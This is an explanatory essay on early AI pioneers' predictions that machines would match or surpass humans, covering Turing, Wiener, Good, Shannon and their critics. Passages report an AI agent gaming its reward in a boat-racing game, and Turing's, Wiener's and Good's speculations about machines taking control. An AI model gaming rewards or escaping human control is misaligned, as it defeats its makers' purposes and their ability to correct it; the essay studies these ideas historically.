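# Early AI pioneers' predictions that machines would surpass humans, and how they were received

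## Who were the pioneers, and what kinds of prediction did they make?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. From the 1940s on, several founders of AI or of computing itself publicly predicted that machines would one day match or overtake humans. Some meant human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. The British mathematician I. J. Good went further and described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every person in all intellectual activities. A few of these founders gave dates, mostly before 2000, and those dates passed without any such machine.

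The idea that machines would surpass humans is older than the computer. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were evolving and would eventually enslave people.

### The people

Alan Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. The University of Manchester appointed him to its mathematics department in September 1948, expecting him to lead the software work on its new computer, according to the university's *The Manchester Mark 1*. His wartime codebreaking was still secret, so his readers in 1950 knew him as a mathematician. Good had worked on ciphers with him during the war, stayed in government research for years afterwards, and was much less well known to the public. Norbert Wiener, a mathematics professor at the Massachusetts Institute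 of Technology (MIT), had many lay readers for his book *Cybernetics* (1948), on control and communication in animals and machines.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, created information theory, the mathematics of coding and transmitting messages. By the time he moved to MIT in the late 1950s, he was one of the most respected engineers in America.

Herbert Simon was a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, known for studying how organizations make decisions. Allen Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that served the US Air Force. Simon, Newell and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic.

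John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky were in their late twenties and had not yet established their reputations when they signed *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) with Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester. McCarthy was then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, and Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. Both soon moved to MIT. Minsky stayed, but McCarthy left in 1962 for a full professorship at Stanford, where his AI project began in June 1963, according to SAILDART, an archive of the Stanford laboratory's files. By the mid-1960s, each ran one of the world's leading AI groups. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist of about the same age at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, worked separately on a machine he called the perceptron.

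### The computers they had

In 1950 a leading computer could do arithmetic and very little else. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, put the Manchester machine's memory at about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes. By the figures in the University of Manchester's *Mark 1 Story*, it took about 1.8 milliseconds per instruction, or some 550 instructions a second. Its users looked for large prime numbers and did calculations in optics. It was already far faster than people at that kind of work. According to a 1951 report reprinted in The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer*, its commercial successor could multiply 600 pairs of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, a normal day's work for someone with a desk calculator. Assuming an eight-hour day, the machine was about fourteen thousand times faster.

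By 1956 Newell, Shaw and Simon could use RAND's JOHNNIAC, which weighed two and a half tons, had 5,000 vacuum tubes and cost $470,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *JOHNNIAC CPU*. *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1955) listed its main memory as 4,096 words of 40 bits, again about 20 kilobytes. But it added two numbers in 15 microseconds, not counting the time to fetch them, which made it roughly a hundred times faster than the Manchester computer. It averaged 15 hours between errors. On machines of this class, one program could find proofs in elementary logic, and another, by Arthur Samuel of IBM, could improve its own play at checkers.

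In 1970, McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford had two linked processors, each with about 64,000 words of core memory, according to its own inventory (SAILDART's *Facilities* (1971)). Each word was 36 bits long (Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Facilities* (1975)), so the total was about 590 kilobytes, which some twenty people at a time would soon be sharing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Power and Presence* (1998) that a single AI program had about a million instructions per second to work with, and that this hardly changed between 1960 and 1990 because researchers moved to cheaper computers about as fast as computers improved.

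The best-known AI robot of 1970 was Shakey, a wheeled vehicle with a television camera that the Stanford Research Institute controlled by radio from a large computer. Its makers greatly simplified its surroundings by filling the rooms with plain blocks and wedges painted red, grey or white, choosing floor tiles without visible markings, and arranging the lighting to remove most shadows. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day it could plan how to push some blocks to a goal and carry out the plan over several hours. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprinted a project report in which the team called its first step towards general vision "very small indeed".

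### Dartmouth, and two ways to build a thinking machine

The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in 1956. The workshop was McCarthy's idea, and its four proposers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month study by ten people. Their premise was that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They listed seven topics, including language, abstraction, "neuron nets" and machines that improve themselves. They granted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers.

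The workshop was modest, as McCarthy recalled it three decades later in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a note he wrote without consulting documents or other people. The foundation gave $7,500, half of what the proposers wanted, and the money came too late for most people's summer plans. Some invitees never came. Most of the others made short stays that did not all overlap, and they did no real joint work and wrote no report. McCarthy wrote that "Minsky and I had theories," but only Samuel and the team of Newell, Simon and Shaw had results from programs that ran.

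McCarthy still thought the workshop was important, largely because of its name. Shannon had insisted on a modest title for a book he and McCarthy were editing, one that didn't hint at machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian, and for the workshop he chose the name "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast". When he and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met with enthusiasm.

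Newell and Simon's program, the Logic Theory Machine, is an early case of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. It stored formulas as strings of symbols, along with rules for getting from one formula to another, and searched for a chain of steps from the axioms to the theorem. With ten possible steps at every point, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, which is too many to try. So the programmers gave it rules of thumb about which steps looked promising, a method that researchers came to call heuristic programming.

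Rosenblatt's perceptron was a learning network made of many simple units, whose connections changed as it received examples. The US Navy's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) described how it learned. At first the perceptron responded to shapes at random. With further exposure, its connections changed until particular responses went with particular classes of shape, such as squares, triangles or people, without anyone writing a rule for what makes a triangle. Rosenblatt's group first tried the theory on an ordinary IBM computer, which had to work through the connections one by one.

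In the 1950s symbolic AI and neural nets did not yet have rival camps. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on neural nets and built a machine that simulated their learning. Turing also leaned towards learning. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes a 1951 talk in which he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a structure its makers had fixed in advance. In 1963 Shannon described "logical" and "heuristic" approaches, which both fall under symbolic AI, and a "neurological" one. He pointed out that the largest simulated nets had a few thousand cells, compared with about ten billion in the brain (the true figure is nearer 86 billion).

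Symbolic AI went on to dominate the field until the 1990s. Since about 2010, the major advances have come from deep neural networks, for which the perceptron was a rudimentary precursor (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). A forecaster in the 1950s could therefore be right about what machines would do but wrong about which kind of machine would do it. Simon, in particular, based his forecasts on symbolic programs.

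### Four kinds of statement

People who quote the pioneers often confuse four kinds of statement, all of which an engineer in 1960 might have made. "A machine could in principle write a great novel" is a claim of possibility. It has no date, and no number of failed attempts can refute it, though one success would prove it. "By 1975 a machine will write a novel that wins a major prize" is a task prediction. It names one task and a deadline, so anyone can check it once the deadline passes. "By 1990 machines will do every kind of intellectual work as well as we do" is a general prediction, and somebody has to decide what "every kind" covers before checking it. "I hope the machines take over, because they would run things better" expresses a hope, as another engineer might express a fear. Listeners learn what she would welcome, but almost nothing about when it might happen or how likely she thinks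 it is.

Actual statements rarely fit just one of these categories. In his 1950 paper, Turing made a claim of possibility, that there are "imaginable computers" which could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and a few pages later he made a prediction with a date. Shannon's often-repeated remark about robots and dogs sounds like a forecast but also, at least partly, like a hope.

Mixing predictions about specific tasks with predictions about general AI is most misleading for Simon's 1957 talk. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. He also said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future", but gave no date. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, infers from the two predictions together that Simon expected highly general AI within a few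 decades. That is probably a fair reading of his outlook, but the ten-year deadline applied only to chess and a few other named tasks, so he did not predict human-level AI by 1967.

### What it takes to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires a date, an event defined clearly enough that an optimist and a sceptic would agree on whether it had happened, and some statement of the forecaster's confidence. The stated confidence is easy to overlook, but it matters because two people can make the same wrong prediction and deserve quite different scores. Under a standard scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. If the event never happens, someone who gave it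 90% receives 0.81, while someone who gave it 60% receives 0.36. If neither had stated a probability, nobody could now tell which of them was reckless.

Turing came close to meeting all these conditions. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about a billion bits would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A billion bits was some six thousand times the memory of the Manchester machine, and about two hundred times the core memory at Stanford in 1970. His prediction included a date and a testable event, but he expressed his confidence in it only with the words "I believe", since the 70% is the interrogator's chance of being right.

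The Dartmouth proposal predicted that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in a summer, but it didn't define such an advance clearly enough to test the prediction. McCarthy later judged the workshop important but its direct scientific results meager, so the forecast could be judged right or wrong. Good made the most clearly specified prediction. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which gives a deadline, a defined event and a probability somewhere above 50%.

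Statements as complete as Good's are rare, and even vague ones are less common than the famous quotations suggest. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would move towards human-level AI. He suspects that researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected it. If so, the surviving predictions are a poor guide to what the typical researcher of 1960 believed, because bold statements were more likely to be published and repeated.

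## What did Turing, Wiener and Good foresee, and who answered them?

In his 1950 paper, Turing stated his beliefs about thinking machines openly because he saw no use in concealing them. He argued that conjectures do no harm as long as readers can tell them from proved facts. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

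### What Turing predicted, and for when

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000, a machine with a billion bits of memory would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

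Turing calculated the memory figure roughly. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, supposed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits. He doubted that computers had to get any faster, and saw programming as the main problem. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could fill the memory in fifty years if they worked every day and discarded nothing (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

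Turing gave two more timescales on BBC radio. The first came in May 1951, in a series of talks by computer builders. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from transcripts. Turing called it "probable" that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was answering. This forecast is stronger than his 1950 one, which allowed for questioners guessing right up to 70% of the time, because people who guess that well don't find it extremely difficult.

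Turing sounded far more cautious eight months later, in a radio discussion in January 1952. Max Newman, the Manchester mathematics professor who had taught him at Cambridge, asked about a machine standing any chance with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would take "at least 100 years". In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes this as his real view and calls the forecast for 2000 a myth. But Turing's 1950 paper does contain that forecast, and its rules didn't bar any questions either. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Turing had different interrogators in mind. He may well have, because Newman, who was far from an average interrogator, had just said that he would like to make up some of the questions. Turing may also have become warier. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected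 that people had taken the paper badly and that this was making him "excessively cautious".

### Machines taking control

None of those dates was for machines overtaking people, which Turing discussed in two talks in 1951. One of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was for a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He gave no date, but argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He thought intellectuals would resist for fear of losing their jobs.

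In his talk of May 1951, Turing gave a loose timeframe for machines coming to think better than people. If it ever happened, he said, it would almost certainly be "within the next millennium", and he described the danger as remote but not astronomically remote. He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species. It is too early to judge this prediction, which is separate from his famous fifty-year prediction about a five-minute conversation.

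### Did the 1950 prediction come true?

By 2000, computers had the memory Turing had predicted. An ordinary desktop had 64 to 128 megabytes of working memory, and 128 megabytes is 1.07 billion bits. But at Turing's centenary in June 2012, the BBC's *Alan Turing* reported that scientists had still not created a machine that could pass his test.

Two years later the promoters of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, said it had passed the Turing test because it had convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human in five-minute chats. IEEE Spectrum rejected the claim as hype, though Turing had said in 1952 that the machine could use all sorts of tricks. The small sample is a better reason for doubt, because with thirty judges the margin of error on a score of 33% is about 17 percentage points either way.

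Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen provided much better evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), for which they ran the game almost as Turing described it. Each interrogator spent five minutes typing to a person and a language model at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it over the real human 73% of the time. They were therefore right in only 27% of games, while Turing had predicted they would be right in no more than 70%. Without the role, the model still passed for human in 36% of games. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 23%, not far below the 30% that Turing's prediction required, so his threshold wasn't especially high.

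The prediction was therefore false in 2000 and true by 2025, after about 75 years instead of 50. If "probable" meant anything above 50%, its Brier penalty for 2000 is more than 0.25. Turing's later answer to Newman now looks too pessimistic, at least for ordinary interrogators. Jones and Bergen barred no questions, and the machine did more than stand a chance after 73 years. Specialists looking for a model's weaknesses would be a harder test.

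He also badly underestimated the computing needed to succeed. Another model that passed, Meta's Llama 3.1, stores 405 billion numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 6.5 trillion bits, about 6,500 times his figure. To produce each fragment of a word, it needs roughly two arithmetic operations per stored number, which would have taken the Manchester computer of 1950 about 47 years. Smaller models might do nearly as well, but he was wrong that speed hardly mattered.

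Turing did much better at predicting the method. Nobody wrote those trillions of bits by hand, and the models got their abilities by learning, which is Gonçalves's main reason for saying that they meet Turing's test. Still, Turing hoped that human-like failings would come from the teaching "without special 'coaching'", and the instruction to play a shy young person looks a lot like coaching. As for his belief about language, people in 2026 do speak casually of machines thinking, but plenty of others still contradict them.

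### Jefferson, Newman and Aiken

People were already arguing about thinking machines when Turing's paper came out. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Gonçalves (2024) reconstructed the debate from newspapers and archives, and concluded that Turing designed the test largely as a reply to his critics. The most prominent critic was Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, who gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" in London on 9 June 1949. *The Times* reported it the next day under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man".

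Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. He also objected that nerve impulses are partly chemical and that sex hormones shape animal behaviour in ways no automaton shares. An engineer might build a mechanical tortoise that fooled people, he said, but a real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He thought language marked the leap from the highest animals to man.

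A reporter then reached Turing, who told *The Times*, "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets," adding that the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. Newman wrote to the paper with a more sober account of the Manchester computer's work on prime numbers. Others were alarmed. A Catholic priest's letter to *The Times* and an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* both cited *Erewhon* as a warning and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Turing took the reference from these opponents when he cited the novel in 1951.

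Turing's considered reply to Jefferson was that the demand for feeling would rule out other people as well as machines. We could be certain that a machine feels only by being the machine, and the same is true of another person. Since we credit other people with thought because of how they talk, Turing proposed treating machines the same way. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not to a spring day, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss good, sustained answers as "an easy contrivance".

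Turing and Jefferson were partly arguing about different things. Jefferson said that producing a passable sonnet would not be enough, and never denied that a machine could do it. Turing was right about what machines can produce. In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-expert readers to tell a language model's poems from those of famous poets, and the readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Machines have turned out to be capable of conversation too. No imitation game can settle the separate question of whether any machine feels anything. Turing granted that consciousness was mysterious, but he didn't think people had to solve that mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

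Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computing pioneer, raised another objection. Since 1946 he had been telling the public that computers only do what their operators instruct them to do, a view he also found in the writings of Ada Lovelace, who described Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the 1840s. He repeated it in the 1951 radio talks, and Newman and Turing both answered him. Newman took a middle position, warning listeners against picturing a machine that understands its orders, since it "obeys" them only as a train obeys the points on the track. But he pointed out that a fairly short program can set off operations too complex for its author to predict, so Lovelace's dictum needed "to be received with some reserve". Jones records that Turing went further, agreeing that the machine does what we order it to do but seeing no need to suppose that "we know what we are doing".

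Turing had few allies in public. The reviewer for *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine, disliked his talk because he thought it rested on a misuse of the word "thinks". The BBC estimated that about 100,000 people heard the 1952 discussion, according to IEEE Spectrum. Of the listeners it polled, 54% gave the discussion an A or A+, while one thought it sad to hear learned men "wasting 45 minutes in such a fashion".

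In America, Howard Aiken, who built Harvard's computers, made the flattest denial. "They can't think any more than a stone," he said in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950). He continued, "There is no substitute for the mathematician, and there never will be." One reason he gave, according to the article, was that a mathematician first had to break the problem into additions and subtractions and remove errors in how the sender had stated it, which took thought of a very high order. For a problem about a bomber's fuel use, one of Aiken's staff spent two days preparing the tape. The machine then took thirty-six hours to do what would have taken him a month of round-the-clock work by hand.

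Aiken's description was accurate in 1950, but it doesn't support the word "never". He assumed that the division of labour in his own laboratory was permanent, although preparing a problem is itself intellectual work that a machine might come to do. Programs that translated formulas into machine instructions were in common use by the end of the decade, and by 2026 AI systems could prove new theorems from a statement in ordinary mathematical language.

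### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

The same article presented Norbert Wiener as the most eloquent spokesman for the other side. He said that computers, like people, remember, choose and correct their own mistakes. His interest came partly from war work, when he helped to design a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a plane would go. He had also proposed adding the pilot's probable evasive manoeuvres to the calculation. By 1947 the uses of such work frightened him so much that he refused to address a Harvard symposium on computing.

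In May 1960 Wiener published his fears in *Science*, under the title *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that a learning machine could produce things its makers had not put into it, although most people reassured themselves that this was impossible. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted how it judged positions, and after some hours of practice it could beat Samuel. A maker may therefore not understand the strategy his machine has arrived at. Given time he could perhaps work it out, but people think more slowly than machines act, and he might finish long after the machine had done the damage.

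A machine pursues the goal it has, which may not be the one its makers meant. Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He warned that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

Samuel answered Wiener in September, in the same journal and under the same title with "A Refutation" added. He was well placed to object because Wiener had relied so heavily on Samuel's program. His argument has four premises and one exception, and some of the premises hold up better than others.

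1. *Machines exceed their makers only in the way that a car outruns its designer.* This works for speed at arithmetic. It doesn't work for checkers, where Samuel's program beat him at the very judgement he had tried to give it. A car's designer is not trying to run.
2. *Nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, unless it malfunctions.* In one sense this is true, because the program and its data fix the result. But Newman and Turing had already explained on the radio why it gives so little comfort: an author can fix a result without being able to foresee it.
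3. *A machine has no will. Its goals are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down.* Grant all of it, and Wiener's warning still stands, because the machine he feared is an obedient one. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a small case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon hitting the same targets over and over, caught fire, rammed other boats, never finished the race, and scored about 20% more than human players.
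4. *Even a machine that rewrites its own rules, or designs a better machine, does so only on instruction, and an unbridgeable gap separates that from a will of its own.* To deny this, Samuel thought, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. That was his conviction, not a demonstration. Turing, who was quite content to call the brain a sort of machine, would have taken the second option without much distress.

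Samuel concluded from these premises that machines could not transcend human intelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four are true, since a machine without a will could still outthink people at any task they gave it.

Samuel made an exception for neural nets. He wrote that nobody would know their internal connections, so their behaviour would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. He set them aside because the largest that anyone could build in 1960 were closer in size to the nervous system of a flatworm than to a human brain. If practical machines of this kind ever appeared, he wrote, people would have to look at them much more closely than he or Wiener had done. Today's leading AI systems are all neural nets, so by its own terms his refutation no longer covers them.

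Wiener's premise about speed has held up, with a qualification. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nobody there understood the fault quickly enough to prevent the loss, but people did eventually stop the program, and stock exchanges have automatic halts for such cases. Speed is a reason to build safeguards into a machine beforehand, but it doesn't show that they must fail.

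### Good's explosion and his moving dates

In 1950 Turing asked whether machines could have ideas that led to further ideas. He compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, a neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were below the critical size, and asked whether a machine could be above it.

I. J. Good applied a similar idea to the design of machines. The best-known version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine would by definition surpass every person at all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design an even better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He predicted that people would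 fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of this argument follows from Good's definition, but an intelligence explosion also requires that the gains not dwindle. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, because the easy improvements are found first, no successor is ever even 22% more capable than the first machine. Good's definition doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he needed evidence about how hard improvements are to find.

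In earlier versions, Good started with a less intelligent machine. In a 1962 passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he proposed building one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form, so he reasoned that getting to the lizard was most of the work. He thought a machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper one. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

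He attached dates to all this four times in eleven years.

| Forecast made | Event | Central date | Range | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 | 1972 to 1989 | 20 (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine that sets off an explosion in science | 1978 | None given | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | None given | By the end of 2000, "more probable than not" | Up to 35 |
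| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 (14 to 34) |

The first range comes from his own formula, 20 years multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives 30 years and 13.3 years. The estimate held only if a useful artificial brain was built within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on". If he meant, say, a 60% chance, and put half of that before the central date, he was giving only about a 30% chance of success by 1979, which is a good deal less rash than the date alone suggests.

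Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, so the wait he predicted grew from 20 years to 24. Some of the change may be because he was predicting something different, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful artificial brain. But his 1962 forecast already included an intelligence explosion, and over the next eight years his central date became sixteen years later. He learned something from the delay, because he kept moving the date. But he barely widened his range, from about 17 years to 20, even though the first decade had given him good reason to doubt that he could date the event at all. His last range ended in 2004, and by December 2026 nobody had built a machine that fitted his definition.

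Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

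## What did Claude Shannon say about machines overtaking people, and did he mean it?

Shannon's best-known remark about the future combines his answers to two questions in an interview that the science magazine *Omni* published in August 1987. In nearly these words, he first said that he was "rooting for the machines" and later, answering a different question, pictured a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans".

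### Two answers made into one

When Shannon was about seventy, Anthony Liversidge asked him whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am rooting for machines," answered Shannon, who collected chess machines. "I have always been on the machines' side." His wife Betty added that some people got very angry when he said that. The exchange appears in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, a longer version of Liversidge's magazine interview.

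Shannon then said he didn't know whether machines would replace people, and called it a hard question. He thought machines might be able to do almost everything better than people "within a century or so". He said they already did factory work better, and that "the highly intellectual stuff" would come later.

Liversidge asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be people's friends. Shannon thought they would, but not for quite a while, and he could easily imagine being friends with one himself. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and since microchips kept getting smaller and faster, he could see machines getting better than people. Some time in the future, he said, "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

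Shannon sided with the machines while talking about chess, before anyone had mentioned dogs. He compared humans to dogs later, in a conversation about friendship. The comparison is warmer in that context, since most owners are fond of their dogs, but it still places humans below machines because dogs don't make decisions such as where the household lives.

The magazine's wording was a little different, to judge by the copy in Wikiquote's *Claude Elwood Shannon*, which volunteers maintain.

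| Point | Longer text | *Omni*, as copied by Wikiquote | Joined quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| His side | "rooting for machines" | "rooting for the machines!", and later "Ha-ha!" | "rooting for the machines", placed second |
| Other people's reaction | "very angry" | "livid" | Missing |
| Whether machines will replace people | "I don't know" | "I can't say" | Missing |
| Machines doing almost everything better | "may be possible within a century or so" | "Within a century or so", with no "may" | Missing |
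| The dogs | "sometime in the future" | "a time in the future" | "a time", placed first |

The omission of "may" matters most because it turns a possibility into a general prediction with a date. The longer text is probably closer to what Shannon said, since it reads like unedited speech and a magazine editor had good reason to tighten it. But it too is incomplete, as it lacks an answer about mathematics that appears in *Omni*. The joined quotation shares the phrases "a time" and "the machines" with *Omni*, so whoever made it probably worked from the magazine.

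That had happened by the week of Shannon's death on 24 February 2001. On 1 March, Fehlinger (2001), in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*, forwarded a message in which a friend had added the quotation to a death notice. The friend gave it as two consecutive sentences, with no sign of a gap.

Later versions often join the sentences with "and", which makes Shannon seem to cheer for people becoming pets. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* ran it that way under a headline calling it "a warning about superintelligent AI". That description fits poorly, since people don't usually root for what they are warning about, and the article itself interprets the dogs as a picture of companionship and loyalty. It also places the remark in a conversation about the limits of digital computers and about neural networks, but Shannon had been asked about making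 friends with robots. The blog (Roughly) Daily used almost the same words as an epigraph to an admiring post about Shannon's engineering.

### Early caution, 1950 to 1963

Shannon's remarks from the 1950s are mostly about what counts as thinking. In February 1950 he told The Saturday Evening Post that machines would force people either to admit that "mechanized thinking" was possible or "to further restrict our concept of thinking". He was making a shrewd guess about how people would react, not predicting that machines would overtake them, and he gave no date. In the same article, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, was already insisting that no machine could take the place of the scientist.

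By March 1951 Shannon was showing other scientists a machine that learned. Soni and Goodman (2017), in *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of their biography *A Mind at Play*, describe Theseus, a three-inch wooden mouse with copper whiskers. A magnet under the floor pulled it through a maze. When it hit a wall, telephone relays switched and sent it another way. The relays stored the directions that had worked, so on its second run the mouse went easily to a piece of metal "cheese". *Popular Science* ran the headline "This Mouse Is Smarter Than You Are". Shannon said the maze was really solving the mouse, and liked to point out that the memory and the moving magnet were both in the maze.

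Gonçalves records that Shannon visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950. In 1953 Shannon wrote that Samuel Butler's chapter on machines in *Erewhon* now seemed "disturbingly prophetic". In 1956 he and McCarthy wrote a preface to a book they edited, for which Shannon had insisted on a modest title. They said that no existing machine could "even make a start" at Turing's test. They reported Turing's speculation that machines would pass it within a few decades, but added no forecast of their own.

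At a 1961 panel discussion, in remarks that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon described a chart that a mathematician friend, Ed Moore, had once shown him. Moore had arranged scientists who worked with computers along a line by how far they believed computers resembled brains or could think. Those who saw computers as "glorified slide rules" were on the far right, and those who felt computers were already doing "something pretty close to thinking" were on the far left. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center". Shannon put John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who argued with McCarthy and Minsky at the same event, close to the exact centre, and called Pierce's position very sound.

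Shannon then explained why he did not take a bolder view. He said a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate any machine that somebody could describe exactly, including the brain, if the brain is a machine. But he added that the imitation would generally run much more slowly than the original, and that somebody would first have to write the exact description. Nobody could do that for the brain, because nobody knew its circuitry in detail or even how its individual components worked.

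Shannon also saw little similarity between how computers and brains operated. A single wrong connection would generally make a computer of 1961 go wrong, but a brain keeps working with many faulty parts and with local wiring that looks rather random. The computer did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's cells seemed to be active at once. Shannon suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a new type of computer, in which whole groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. He thought such a machine would be very difficult to invent.

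This is a good description of today's neural nets, whose abilities are spread over billions of numbers, and it may be his most foresighted remark on the subject. He was only partly right about the hardware. Neural nets run on digital chips, which do many operations at once but whose wiring is as exact as any computer's in 1961. Engineers avoided much of the difficulty of inventing the arrangement by letting the network learn it.

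In a 1963 article from a lecture series for Rice University's fiftieth anniversary, Shannon considered what people would do if machines got smarter than they are and started to take over. He wrote that, judging from the intelligence of existing machines and the difficulty of programming anything general, this problem was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. Over the next ten or twenty years, he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming but little that was spectacular from neural nets, unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the nervous system. He thought first-rate translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning, which he called a formidable step. He was right about neural nets and translation.

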